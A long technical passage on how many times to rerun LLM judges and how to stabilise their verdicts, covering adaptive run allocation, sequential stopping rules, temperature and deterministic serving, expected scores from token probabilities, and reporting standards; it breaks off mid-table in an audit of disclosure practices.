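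Repeated runs also make sense when the rules prescribe the judge and the prompt. A leaderboard may require a certain model, or a team may track its own system with the same judge for months. The score is then meant to reflect that judge's preferences, so run noise is the main error left in each item's score. In Kishore's example, the reliability of a single fixed setup is .93 with one run and would be .98 with five. The higher figure describes only that judge's opinion under that prompt and doesn't imply that another judge would agree.

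The third case is a shortage of items. A benchmark may have only 50 tasks, or each new response may require an expensive agent run or an expert's label. Even then, a new prompt wording can be a better use of a call than an exact repeat. Messing compared the options on 200 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test that needs no judge. Asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a plan based on a design study. Using every call on a new question worked well until the questions ran out, after which the error stopped falling. The design-study plan switched to new prompt wordings at that point, and at the larger budgets its error was about half that of the plan that used only new questions.

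## Stopping early and adding runs where verdicts vary

A minority of items usually causes most of a judge's instability, so running every item the same number of times wastes calls on the steady ones. In Ayyagari's ten runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro, repeats on comparisons whose verdict never changed made up 79% of all calls. A team can't tell in advance which items will be steady, but it can check the verdicts as they arrive and use its remaining calls on the items that vary.

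### Three items and 30 calls

Suppose a judge's scores on three items have variances across runs of 0.1, 0.4 and 1.0, and the budget is 30 calls. If each item gets ten runs, the standard errors of the three averages are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.32, so the third average is about three times as uncertain as the first.

Dividing the calls in proportion to the variances gives the items 2, 8 and 20 runs. Each item's average then has a standard error of √0.05, or 0.22. Running every item equally often would take 20 runs per item, or 60 calls, to reach that standard error on the third item.

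The saving depends on how unequal the variances are. To reach the same worst-case error, equal repetition needs

(number of items × largest variance) / (sum of the variances)

times as many calls. Here that is 3 × 1.0 / 1.5, or 2. If all items were equally noisy, it would be 1 and there would be nothing to save.

The best way to divide runs among items also depends on which error matters. Lee and colleagues show that the number of runs for each item should be proportional to its variance to limit the largest error on any item, but to its standard deviation to limit the total squared error. Using the standard deviation is also best for estimating the overall average of a fixed set of items.

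| Division of 30 calls | Runs per item | Largest standard error of an item | Standard error of the overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 10, 10, 10 | 0.32 | 0.129 |
| By variance | 2, 8, 20 | 0.22 | 0.129 |
| By standard deviation | 5, 10, 15 | 0.26 | 0.119 |

Dividing runs among items in proportion to their variance doesn't make the overall average any more precise than an equal split, whatever the variances are. Moving runs between items therefore mainly helps teams that use the individual scores, and does little for a team that needs only a benchmark score.

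### ROBIN and ROBIN-HOOD

*LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* gives a procedure for splitting runs among items according to their variance. Its first method, ROBIN, assumes that the variances are known. It divides each item's variance by the number of runs the item has had and gives the next call to the item with the largest result. In the example, the results after one run each are 0.1, 0.4 and 1.0, so the third item gets the next call, which lowers its result to 0.5. That is still the largest, so the third item gets another call, and the second item gets the one after that. After 30 calls in total, the items have had 2, 8 and 20 runs.

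With K items and B calls, the error bound for ROBIN is

√( (2 × sum of the variances / B) × ln(2K/δ) ).

With probability at least 1 − δ, every item's average is within this bound of the judge's long-run average for that item. For the three items and a δ of 5%, the bound is 0.69 points, compared with 0.98 points when every item is run the same number of times.

In practice the variances are unknown, so the second method, ROBIN-HOOD, estimates them along the way:

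1. Run every item the same number of times.
2. Estimate each item's variance from its scores, then raise the estimate to an upper bound, so that an item doesn't lose runs because its first scores happened to be close together.
3. Divide each upper bound by the item's number of runs and give the next call to the item with the largest result.
4. Update that item's estimate and repeat step 3 until the budget runs out.

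The upper bound is the estimated variance divided by 1 − √(c/n), where n is the item's number of runs and c depends on the confidence required. If c is 20, the bound is twice the estimate after 80 runs and 1.25 times the estimate after 500.

The experiments used 1,000 prompt-response pairs from HelpSteer2, a dataset with human ratings of helpfulness, correctness, complexity and verbosity. Two small judges, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 nano, scored every response 30 times on each quality, on a scale from 0 to 4. The methods then simulated calls to a judge by drawing from its stored scores. For GPT-4.1 nano, the table gives the largest error on any of the 1,000 pairs, averaged over 50 simulations.

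| Quality | Equal, 50,000 calls | ROBIN-HOOD, 50,000 calls | Equal, 100,000 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.451 | 0.300 | 0.321 |
| Helpfulness | 0.413 | 0.265 | 0.291 |
| Verbosity | 0.455 | 0.342 | 0.322 |
| Complexity | 0.437 | 0.368 | 0.320 |

*LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* concludes that ROBIN-HOOD reaches the same worst-case error as equal repetition with about half the calls. Across both judges, this was true in four of the eight comparisons. Because the error of equal repetition is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of calls, equal repetition would have needed between about 70,000 and 121,000 calls to match ROBIN-HOOD's error at 50,000. ROBIN-HOOD therefore saved between 29% and 59% of the calls.

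These budgets are far larger than most teams would consider. Fifty thousand calls averages 50 runs per item, and the first round alone took about 20. A team planning three or eleven runs per item would use them all before finishing the first round.

The error bound for ROBIN-HOOD has the same form as ROBIN's, with a larger constant, but it doesn't cover these experiments because it requires a first round of 16 × ln(4KB/δ) runs per item. With the experiments' δ of 0.007, that is about 385 runs per item, which across all items comes to nearly eight times the budget of 50,000 calls. The researchers instead chose a setting that worked well on their data, so the gains could be smaller on other data.

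### When the first round misjudges an item

A short first round can make an unstable item look steady. With a first round of 11 runs per item instead of 20, ROBIN-HOOD had lost its advantage over equal repetition by 50,000 calls, and its error had stopped falling.

The likely reason is that some items got the same score on every run in the first round. An item whose score differs on 10% of runs has a 12% chance of showing no variation in 20 runs and a 31% chance in 11. When that happens, its estimated variance is zero, even after multiplying by a safety factor, so the item gets no more runs.

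Lee and colleagues avoid this by adding a fixed amount to every estimated standard deviation instead of multiplying it. Their theory prescribes an amount that is too large for small budgets. For 1,000 items with 20 runs each on a scale from 0 to 4, it would be more than four points, while the largest possible standard deviation on that scale is two. In their tests, a version without the addition did as well or better. For a judge that chooses between two verdicts, a smaller correction is to add one imaginary run of each verdict to the count. After five identical runs, the estimated share of the other verdict is then one in seven instead of zero.

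Adaptive runs can also bias the averages. Suppose a judge passes an item 90% of the time, the first round has five runs, and only items with mixed verdicts get more. The item has a 59% chance of five passes, in which case its recorded pass rate stays at 100%. Otherwise, the extra runs bring the rate close to 90%. The recorded rate is about 96% on average, so a benchmark on which most items usually pass would get too high a score. Lee and colleagues remove this bias by using the first round only to plan the second and calculating the final scores from new runs, but they have to discard the earlier scores.

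### Stopping a vote with a Beta posterior

A team that wants a majority verdict can stop repeating runs once the leading verdict is far enough ahead. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (Saparkhan, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) describes a common rule for when to stop, which Aggarwal and colleagues introduced in 2023 for answers to reasoning problems.

Let p be the leading verdict's long-run share of the votes for the top two verdicts. The rule first treats every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After v₁ votes for the leader and v₂ for the runner-up, p follows a Beta(v₁ + 1, v₂ + 1) distribution, whose height at p is proportional to p^v₁ × (1 − p)^v₂. The area under this curve above p = 1/2 is the probability that the leader is the settled verdict. Voting stops when this probability passes a threshold, such as 95%.

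| Run | Verdict | Votes | Probability that A is the settled verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1–0 | 75.0% |
| 2 | A | 2–0 | 87.5% |
| 3 | B | 2–1 | 68.8% |
| 4 | A | 3–1 | 81.3% |
| 5 | A | 4–1 | 89.1% |
| 6 | A | 5–1 | 93.8% |
| 7 | A | 6–1 | 96.5% |

Voting stops after the seventh run. Without the one vote for B, it would have stopped after four. If B had two votes, the leader would need eight votes, and if B had three, the leader would need nine. Saparkhan and colleagues use a threshold of 97.5%, which takes at least five runs.

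The next table shows how the 95% rule performs with a limit of 15 runs, for a judge with two possible verdicts.

| Flip rate | Average runs | Items with a declared winner | Declared winners that are not the settled verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.3 | nearly all | almost none |
| 20% | 7.9 | 89% | 0.2% |
| 45% | 12.7 | 31% | 27% |
| 50% | 12.8 | 29% | (no settled verdict) |

At a flip rate of 20%, the rule saves nearly half the calls. If the team takes the majority whenever 15 runs produce no winner, the result matches the settled verdict 99.4% of the time, compared with 99.6% for a fixed vote of 15.

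The stated 95% probability is misleading for close items. At a flip rate of 45%, more than a quarter of the declared winners are wrong. The 95% is correct on average over items whose values of p are spread evenly from 0 to 1, but not for each item. The rule is therefore a good way to save calls on items with a clear favorite, but a declared winner is poor evidence that a particular item has one.

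### Why repeated checks cause false conclusions

A significance test limits false conclusions to 5% only if the user runs it once. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) warns against "peeking", or repeatedly checking the results during data collection and acting on them.

A judge that chooses between A and B by coin toss has a 4.1% chance of producing a split of 15 to 5 or wider in 20 runs, which is significant in a single two-sided test at the 5% level. A user who tests after every run can also stop earlier, at 6–0, 8–1, 10–2, 12–3 or 13–4. Each extra chance to stop raises the probability of wrongly concluding that the judge prefers one option.

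| Runs so far | Probability that some test has been significant |
|---|---|
| 6 | 3.1% |
| 9 | 5.5% |
| 12 | 7.1% |
| 15 | 8.2% |
| 17 | 9.7% |
| 20 | 10.7% |

With no limit on the number of runs, the user would eventually find a significant preference in every coin-tossing judge. Average scores have the same problem. If two systems are equally good, a user who checks ten times at even intervals, using the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors, will find a false difference about 19% of the time.

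Arviv and colleagues correct for this with a method that the statistician Stuart Pocock developed for clinical trials. The user fixes the number of checks in advance and applies the same stricter threshold at each one. For ten checks, the threshold is about 2.56 standard errors, which keeps the total chance of finding a false difference at 5% but makes the interval at each check 30% wider.

If the number of checks isn't fixed in advance, the user can give each check a shrinking share of the permitted error. Shares proportional to 1/t², where t is the number of runs so far, have a finite sum even if the runs never end, so the user can scale them to total 5%, check after every run, and stop at any time.

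Votes between two verdicts allow a simpler rule, a form of the sequential test that Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s for quality control. Voting stops when one verdict leads by d votes. If the likelier verdict has probability p, the chance that the other one wins is exactly

1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))^d).

If the flip rate is 20% and the vote stops once one verdict leads by three, the error rate is 1.5% and the vote takes 4.8 runs on average. A fixed vote of seven runs has a higher error rate. If the flip rate is 40%, stopping at a lead of eight keeps the error rate below 4% and takes 37 runs on average, while a fixed vote needs about 65 runs for a 5% error rate. But this rule always produces a winner eventually, even when both verdicts are equally likely.

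### Refusing to give a verdict

BARS, the method from Liu and colleagues, can also return no verdict. After every run, it calculates the gap between the shares of the two most common verdicts and subtracts a margin for sampling error. If the remaining gap is above a threshold, such as 10 percentage points, BARS continues until it has a set number of identical verdicts in a row, then returns the majority verdict from all the runs. If the gap hasn't passed the threshold after a set number of runs, BARS estimates whether the runs left in the budget could settle the verdict. If so, it uses them and returns the majority verdict. Otherwise, it returns none.

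The margin comes in two versions. The certified version stays valid however often the method checks the gap, because it spreads the permitted error over the runs as described above, but it needs many runs. For two verdicts split 90 to 10, certifying a gap of more than 10 points takes about 200 runs. A split of 70 to 30 takes about 2,000, and 60 to 40 about 22,000. The practical version uses a margin of two standard errors and is not guaranteed to stay valid under repeated checks.

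Identical early verdicts are a problem here too, because they make the estimated error zero. In simulations that allowed a decision after two runs, using a margin based only on the estimated variance led to false certification of about a third of the close items. Adding a term that doesn't depend on the variance eliminated these errors in 200,000 simulated runs.

Liu and colleagues tested the practical version on answers to mathematics problems, not on judges' verdicts. A small Qwen model answered 80 questions from each of two benchmarks, answering each question 16 times.

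| | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MATH (competition problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with a vote of 16 | 88.8% | 73.8% |
| Questions BARS answered | 81.2% | 50.0% |
| Accuracy on those questions | 93.8% | 82.5% |
| Average runs per question, including refusals | 6.2 | 7.8 |

The refused questions were harder, but the 16-run majority was still right on about two-thirds of them (10 of 15 on GSM8K and 26 of 40 on MATH). The gains in accuracy are also within the sampling error for 80 questions. Refusing to answer makes sense when a wrong verdict does more harm than a missing one. If every question needs an answer, a simpler early-stopping rule is better. One such rule, ESC, matched the accuracy of all 16 runs with averages of 4.3 and 6.0 runs.

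### Stopping a whole benchmark

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents optstop, a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that stops an evaluation when its average score is precise enough. The tool calculates a credible interval, a range that contains the true average with a stated probability if the statistical model is right. By default, optstop ends the evaluation when the 97% interval is less than 0.05 wide on a scale from 0 to 1. The same kind of rule can end the repeats of a single item earlier.

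Pilditch tested nine settings, combining three kinds of score with low, middling and high performance. Each setting had about 200 items and ten repeats, or about 2,000 trials. Every evaluation ran to the end, while the tool recorded where it would have stopped.

| Kind of score | Trials before stopping | Average share of trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 318 to 815 | 73% |
| Whole numbers from 0 to 10 | 152 to 857 | 75% |
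| Continuous | 54 to 142 | 95% |

The savings ranged from 57% to 97%. The score at the stopping point differed from the full score by 0.006 on average and by at most 0.022.

These results give little guidance on how many times to rerun a judge. Each repeat generated a new response, so the scores varied with the tested model as well as with any judge. The largest savings also came from skipping items, since the continuous settings stopped before running all 200 items once. Running each item once would have saved 90% of the trials. Pilditch found that ordinary random samples of the same size came similarly close to the full scores, so optstop is useful because it shows when to stop, not because it chooses more informative trials.

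The intervals can be too narrow. In a simulation with pass-or-fail scores, 94% intervals contained the true average only about 80% of the time, probably because they account for uncertainty about the sampled items but not for chance in which items were sampled. These two sources of error were equally large in that simulation, so leaving one out would reduce the coverage from 94% to about 82%.

A fallback rule stops the evaluation when the interval is no longer shrinking much. In a test, a loosely set fallback saved 75% to 81% of the trials whether the user had asked for an interval of 0.05 or 0.005. A team that needs a particular precision should therefore check the final width.

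Arviv and colleagues found similar savings on a leaderboard of 206 models that process images and text. Stopping once the margin narrowed to ±2.5 points saved 80% of the evaluation cost. Their method also lets a user stop once a model is clearly above or below a required score, or once two models are clearly different or close enough to treat as equal. These rules are often more useful for making a decision than a fixed margin is.

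### Rare events

Rules that stop when the results look steady will often miss rare events. If a judge flags a response as dangerous on 2% of runs, the first four runs will all be passes 92% of the time, and the Beta rule will stop. Stopping then gives the correct majority verdict, but doesn't show whether the judge ever flags the response. Similarly, if only one of 200 items is dangerous, an evaluation that ends after 54 items will miss it 73% of the time.

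Pilditch's tool has a safeguard for very low success rates. When the estimated rate is below 1%, it multiplies the interval's width by five before checking whether to stop. In a test with a true rate of 0.65%, the evaluation stopped after 120 trials without the safeguard and estimated the rate at 2.7%. With the safeguard, it continued to 910 trials and estimated 0.8%. That test applied the safeguard to any estimated rate below 10%. The default threshold of 1% might not trigger it in such a case, because the early estimate of 2.7% was above the threshold.

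A safer approach is to exempt rare but serious outcomes from early stopping. The team decides in advance what rate it needs to rule out and completes all the runs needed to do so.

### Fewer, larger rounds

After its first round, ROBIN-HOOD would make about 30,000 calls one after another in the HelpSteer2 experiment, which would take 33 hours at four seconds a call. Running calls in parallel avoids most of the wait but makes the stopping point less exact. In one of Pilditch's tests, a simulation met the stopping rule after 247 trials, but a live evaluation ended after 259, partly because some calls were already under way.

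Lee and colleagues' method needs only two rounds. It uses the first round's results to plan the whole second round, so all the calls in each round can run at once. As the budget grows, its error approaches that of a method given the variances from the start.

A vote can also use two rounds. Suppose that 350 of 500 items never change and the other 150 have a flip rate of 45%. The first round runs every item four times, for 2,000 calls, and the second runs every item with mixed verdicts 11 more times. About 20 of the unstable items will be unanimous by chance and miss the second round, even though they are unstable. The other 130 take another 1,430 calls, bringing the total to 3,430. Running every item 15 times would take 7,500 calls and be hardly more accurate, since either plan picks the settled verdict on about 65% of the unstable items.

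## Getting steadier verdicts without more runs

Even a well-designed vote takes several calls per item. Lower temperature, deterministic serving, token probabilities and better instructions can make verdicts steadier without repeated runs. But a judge that always gives the same answer may still favor it only slightly, and rerunning the judge will no longer reveal that.

### Lower temperature

At temperature zero, a judge that gives A a 52% probability and B 48% returns A on nearly every run, and so does a judge that gives A 99%. The runs agree because the judge picks the most probable token each time, so their agreement doesn't show how strong the preference is.

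The rule is still useful for a judge that returns only a verdict, because its most likely token is also its settled verdict. If the judge splits 52 to 48, one call at temperature zero gives the answer that a vote at temperature 1 would need about 1,700 runs to find, but it doesn't show how close the split was.

This shortcut can fail when the judge generates reasoning before its verdict. Suppose that at temperature 1, one line of reasoning appears in 40% of runs and leads to verdict B, while two others appear in 30% of runs each and both lead to A. In a majority vote over many runs, A would win with about 60% of the votes. At temperature zero, the judge may follow the 40% line every time and always return B.

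Something like this may explain why the judges that Haldar and Hockenmaier tested were slightly less accurate with sampling off than with a majority of three runs. Turning sampling off lowered accuracy by at most 0.7 points compared with an average single run, so it is a reasonable choice for a team that can make only one call.

### Cooling and the wording of the prompt

In August 2026, Feng and colleagues reported that lowering the temperature can make a judge more dependent on how the prompt is worded. They had Qwen3.6-27B judge 40 pairs of answers, using 48 wordings of the instructions and both orders of the answers, with four calls per combination. They then broke down the probability that two calls disagree by cause.

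| Source of disagreement | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness between identical calls | 0.354 | 0.006 |
| Wording of the prompt | 0.011 | 0.054 |
| Order of the answers | 0.055 | 0.178 |

Identical calls disagreed 35% of the time at temperature 1 and less than 1% of the time at temperature 0. But the effect of wording was almost five times as large at temperature 0, and the effect of order was more than three times as large.

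An example with two prompts shows how this can happen even if the judge's preferences don't change. Suppose that at temperature 1, one wording leads the judge to choose A with probability p, and the other leads it to choose B with the same probability. Two identical calls then disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and the disagreement due to wording is ½(2p − 1)². These always add up to ½. Lowering the temperature pushes p toward 1, so disagreement between identical calls falls and disagreement due to wording rises by the same amount. The table starts with p at 60%.

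| Temperature | p | Identical calls | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| 0.2 | 88% | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| 0 | 100% | 0 | 0.50 |

Both wordings give similarly mixed verdicts at temperature 1, but at temperature 0 each gives the same verdict every time, and the two verdicts are opposite. If both wordings favored A, lowering the temperature would move both toward A and the effect of wording would disappear. Qwen's result of 0.054 would occur if the wordings split evenly on about one item in nine and agreed on the rest.

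Lowering Qwen's temperature raised agreement between single calls with different wordings from 57% to 71%, because the calls had much less random noise. A simple check of agreement would therefore have missed the increase in the effect of wording, which Feng and colleagues found only after subtracting that noise. They confirmed the increase on 320 new items with 24 new wordings. Gemma 4 31B showed the same pattern on a smaller scale, with the effect of wording rising by 0.014.

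Lowering the temperature doesn't necessarily make the verdicts worse. Over 240 items, it raised the accuracy of Qwen's four-call votes by about 2.9 points when a coin toss broke ties. But a team that judges at temperature zero will learn little from identical repeats, so any extra calls should use a different wording or reverse the order of the answers.

### Deterministic serving

Setting the temperature to zero leaves some variation between runs, probably because the order in which a server adds numbers depends on the batch size. Deterministic serving usually keeps that order the same for every batch size, so other users' requests don't change the numerical result.

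Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows the effect with a large Qwen model. At temperature zero, 1,000 requests to describe the physicist Richard Feynman produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With the order of the calculations fixed, all 1,000 were identical.

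The fixed order is slower because it can't adapt to the size of the batch. Thinking Machines Lab measured the slowdown in a prototype based on vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives results for SGLang, a similar program. In *LLM-42*, one request that needed deterministic output slowed all 11 requests on an SGLang server. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested vLLM's later deterministic mode on 300 requests that imitated real traffic.

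| Test | Time compared with ordinary serving |
|---|---|
| LMSYS, SGLang, average | 1.3 times |
| Thinking Machines Lab, vLLM prototype | 1.6 times (42 seconds against 26) |
| *LLM-42*, SGLang | 2.2 times |
| Zhao and colleagues, vLLM | 3.4 times (124 seconds against 37) |

The tests used different models and workloads, so they don't show which program is faster. In the vLLM test by Zhao and colleagues, reading the prompts took about twice as long as usual, a smaller slowdown than for the whole job. A judge that reads a long answer and returns one word might therefore lose less time than one that writes an explanation.

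Newer methods recover some of the speed. Zhao and colleagues process each prompt separately, then pad every batch to the same size with dummy entries while the model generates output. This produced 15% to 324% more output per second than vLLM's deterministic mode. It works best when many requests run at once, as in a large evaluation. With only one request, most of the computation goes into the dummy entries.

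Deterministic modes don't always give identical results. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, compared the raw numbers from which a model chooses its next token. On Llama 3.1 8B, the numbers from vLLM's deterministic mode matched in every test. On Gemma 3 4B, all four deterministic setups of vLLM and SGLang had mismatches. In one of them, changing the batch altered the numbers in 103 of 296 comparisons, though most such differences are too small to change the chosen token. Their own system, Vosti, matched in all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. Its guarantee applies only to one fixed setup, so new hardware or software could change the results.

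These modes are mainly an option for teams that run an open model themselves.

Even perfectly deterministic serving returns only one draw from the judge's distribution. SGLang can make sampling at temperature 1 repeatable by attaching a seed to each request. Suppose a judge passes an answer on 60% of runs, but the chosen seed produces a fail. Every rerun with that seed will also produce a fail, so a pilot that reuses it will find no disagreement. Measuring the judge's consistency requires a different seed for each run. The team can then publish the seeds to make the whole vote reproducible.

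Reproducibility helps find software bugs and audit past decisions, but it doesn't help a user decide whether an answer deserved to pass. For that purpose, ordinary repeats would be a better use of the extra computing time.

### An expected score from one call

A judge that returns a bare score has a probability for each possible score. Averaging the scores with those probabilities as weights gives the expected score,

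E = Σ s × P(s),

which is the average the judge would reach over a very long series of runs. Suppose a judge scores two responses and gives these probabilities.

| Response | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | Most likely score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5% | 50% | 40% | 5% | 7 | 7.45 |
| Second | 30% | 50% | 15% | 5% | 7 | 6.95 |

The expected score for the first response is 0.05 × 6 + 0.5 × 7 + 0.4 × 8 + 0.05 × 9, or 7.45. At temperature zero, both responses would score 7. Their expected scores differ by half a point, and finding that difference takes two calls. Estimating it to within a quarter of a point by repeated sampling would take 68 runs of each response, or 136 calls.

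The probabilities also give the judge's pair disagreement directly, without any repeats.

Earlier methods often estimated the probabilities by sampling. According to Haldar and Hockenmaier, G-Eval, an influential scoring method from 2023, ran GPT-4 20 times at temperature 1. *LLMs as Architects and Critics for Multi-Source Opinion Summarization* (2025) used about 100 samples per input. For the first response in the example, averaging 20 samples would give a standard error of 0.15 points, and averaging 100 would give 0.07. Reading the probabilities directly removes this sampling error.

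Wang and colleagues found that the expected score was more accurate than the most likely score in 92 of 120 cases. The next table gives their results for separate scoring on RewardBench, where the judge has to score the better of two responses higher. Each cell shows percent accuracy with the most likely score, then with the expected score.

| Judge | With written reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
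| GPT-4o | 85.1 → 87.4 | 84.0 → 88.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6 → 72.7 | 72.2 → 79.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.4 → 63.8 | 62.7 → 72.1 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 64.3 → 64.6 | 66.0 → 75.2 |

Most of the gain comes from breaking ties. Without reasoning, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of the pairs, and each tie counted as half right. The better response had the higher expected score in 72% of those ties. That adds about 3.7 points, nearly all of the four-point gain. When GPT-4o chose directly between the two responses, where ties are less of a problem, the gain was only 0.8 points.

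*JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) found a similar advantage across 30 combinations of judge and dataset. Expected scores matched human rankings of the responses more closely in most of the valid runs.

Neither study compared expected scores with the average of repeated runs. For a judge that returns a bare score, the expected score should in theory be steadier, because the average of repeated runs is the expected score plus sampling noise. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* treats its average of eight scores as an estimate of the expected score.

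### Where token probabilities fall short

When a judge reasons before scoring, its verdict is mostly fixed by the time its probabilities can be read. This is probably why expected scores helped less in the column with written reasoning. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) describes methods based on a single token's probabilities as inapplicable to reasoning judges. A team can still average the expected scores from several reasoning runs, but it then has to pay for the extra runs.

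Leaving out the reasoning keeps the probabilities informative, but it may make the verdicts worse. In the same RewardBench tests, Llama 3.1 8B chose the better of two responses 74.2% of the time with reasoning and 68.6% without it, even when Wang and colleagues used its probabilities. Thinking before judging made Gemma 4 less consistent but probably more accurate when Feng and colleagues tested it on 32 items. Disagreement between identical calls rose from 1.3% to 9.3%, while the estimated squared error against the correct answers fell.

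Some services don't provide the probabilities. *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* (2026) scored scientific hypotheses with token probabilities from open models but had to prompt a commercial model for an explicit judgment, because its interface didn't provide token probabilities. Others return only part of the distribution. *Auditing the Judge* reports a limit of the 20 most likely tokens. That is enough for a yes-or-no verdict or a scale from 1 to 10, but on a scale from 1 to 100, some of the probability could fall on scores outside those 20.

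An expected score also doesn't show how widely a judge's probabilities are spread. A judge that puts all its probability on 5 and one that splits it evenly between 1 and 9 both have an expected score of 5, so the standard deviation should be reported with the score.

Expected scores don't remove the effect of the prompt either. Feng and colleagues tested *TrustJudge* (2025), a method that combines a judge's probabilities over both orders of the answers. The method raised accuracy and removed the conflicts between orders. The remaining disagreement between prompts was mostly systematic, and doubling the number of calls barely reduced it.

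### Clearer instructions and reference answers

Better instructions can remove some of the uncertainty. In experiments by Yamauchi and colleagues, clear criteria made GPT-4o more consistent when it didn't reason first. Reference answers can improve accuracy, as they did when Zheng and colleagues used GPT-4 to grade mathematics.

Criteria and reference material are also cheap to add. Including 500 tokens of them in every call in the earlier 500-item example would cost $2 with Claude Fable 5.2, while a second run would cost $12. Writing the material may cost more than that, especially if an expert has to do it.

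Haldar and Hockenmaier had judges score the same summaries separately for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 agreed with themselves well on coherence and factual consistency but poorly on fluency, where their agreement with human experts was also low. If a pilot finds this pattern, rewriting the criterion to define the quality more clearly is a better first step than averaging more scores.

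A clearer rule can also make a judge consistent about the wrong thing. Suppose a team replaces "Is the answer well supported?" with "Does the answer cite at least three sources?" The verdicts will probably become steadier, but an answer with three irrelevant sources will pass every time. A new rubric therefore needs to be tested for how often the judge agrees with itself and how often it agrees with people on the same items.

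Worked examples in the prompt have given mixed results. Haldar and Hockenmaier found that they improved neither self-agreement nor agreement with humans. Feng and colleagues compared prompts that contained examples against prompts that simply paraphrased the instructions. With examples, the part of Qwen's disagreement due to wording fell from 0.0034 to 0.0001, but the part due to the order of the answers rose from 0.098 to 0.167. The share of four-call votes that split evenly rose from 28% to 37%. Accuracy fell by 6.4 points when even splits counted as failures. It fell by 1.9 points when a coin toss broke them, though that drop was statistically unclear. A team that tested only different wordings would have concluded that the examples made the judge more stable.

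No single scale is always best either. In *JudgeMoE*, Liu and colleagues tried scales ending at 3, 5, 7, 10 and 100, and each was best for at least one combination of judge and dataset. Using a separate set of human-labeled items to choose the scale and scoring method worked better than always using expected scores on a scale from 1 to 5 or 1 to 10.

### Specialized judges

Prometheus 2, a small open model trained only to grade text, did not stand out in the RewardBench table. With expected scores and no reasoning, it was three points more accurate than Mistral 7B and four points less accurate than Llama 3.1 8B, both general-purpose models of about the same size.

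Decision models, a newer kind of judge, return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. A single request therefore provides probabilities that an ordinary judge's interface may not expose. Rao and Callison-Burch tested two decision models, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, against three low-priced language models. Jev made about 5,000 judgments for six cents. GPT-5.6 Luna cost 29 times as much and Gemini 3.8 Flash 325 times as much.

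The savings came with little loss of accuracy on most tasks. In 27 comparisons with the language models, Jev was significantly better in four and significantly worse in four. The Decider was better in eight and worse in five. Results differed much more on some tasks. On essays by English learners, the Decider matched the human score 47% of the time and Jev only 13%.

Rounding the expected score to the nearest level, instead of taking the most likely answer, helped Jev on four of seven rating tasks and never made it significantly worse. For the Decider, it helped on two tasks and hurt on two. The two scoring methods also presented the answer options differently, so averaging may not fully explain these results.

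A decision model can give a wrong verdict a high probability, and asking an ordinary judge to confirm the verdict is a weak check. When Jev was most confident but wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about half the time if their errors had been independent. For the Decider's most confident errors, they gave the same wrong answer 86.5% of the time.

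## Reporting consistency and checking another team's claim

A team that reports "95% agreement" may have rerun its judge on 20 items or on 2,000, and may have counted agreement in any of several ways. Other people can check the claim only if the team publishes the details in this table.

| Detail | What it lets a reader check |
|---|---|
| Exact version of the judge and dates of the runs | Whether the model could have changed between runs |
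| Full prompt and order of the responses | Whether the result could depend on wording or position |
| Temperature, reasoning setting and output limit | Whether other users can expect the same variation |
| Number of items and how the team chose them | Whether the result applies to the full evaluation |
| Runs per item | How much the data can show about a single item |
| Number of invalid replies and how the team counted them | Whether the agreement rate leaves out failures |
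| Whether any replies came from a cache | Whether the repeats were real |
| Formula for agreement | What the percentage means |
| Interval and what it resamples | Whether the result would hold on new items |
| Rule for combining runs | Whether the figure describes one run, a vote or an average |

A model's public name doesn't identify the version, because a provider can redirect the name to a newer model. Rao and Callison-Burch requested the decision model Jev as "jev-latest" and didn't log the version in their main runs. They logged it in a stability test on the same day, where version 1.13.0 gave all 2,250 replies. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, had every judge rescore the same 12 essays at the start of data collection, when the day changed, and at the end. A shift in those scores could have revealed an unannounced update.

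Sometimes a team can't find out a judge's settings. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) discloses that three of its four judges ran through a service that chose the temperature and random seed without reporting them. The first analysis had also reused replies from a pilot. Requesting those replies again changed 7 to 12 of the 1,152 item scores for each of those three judges, but none of the conclusions.

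The way invalid replies are counted can change an agreement rate. In *SciIntBench* (2026), two judges assessed 21,600 responses to requests involving research misconduct. GPT-5.5 returned a valid verdict on 99.5% of them and Claude Opus 4.7 on 95.5%. The judges agreed on 96.3% of the 20,548 responses for which both gave valid verdicts. Counting the remaining 1,052 as disagreements would lower the rate to 91.6%.

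Ayyagari recommends publishing the results of every run, which lets readers calculate whichever measure they prefer. Readers also need to know if the team revised its prompt along the way. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, asks evaluators to document each revision, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

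### Anand's audit

Few papers disclose all of this. Anand collected 628 papers from 2024 to 2026 using five search queries fixed in advance and drew 320 at random. A language model successfully coded 312 of them. For each question, it had to quote the relevant passage or mark the information as not stated. Of the 312 papers, 227 used a judge to compare AI systems.

| Disclosure | Share of papers |
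|---|---|
| Names the judge model | 91.2% |
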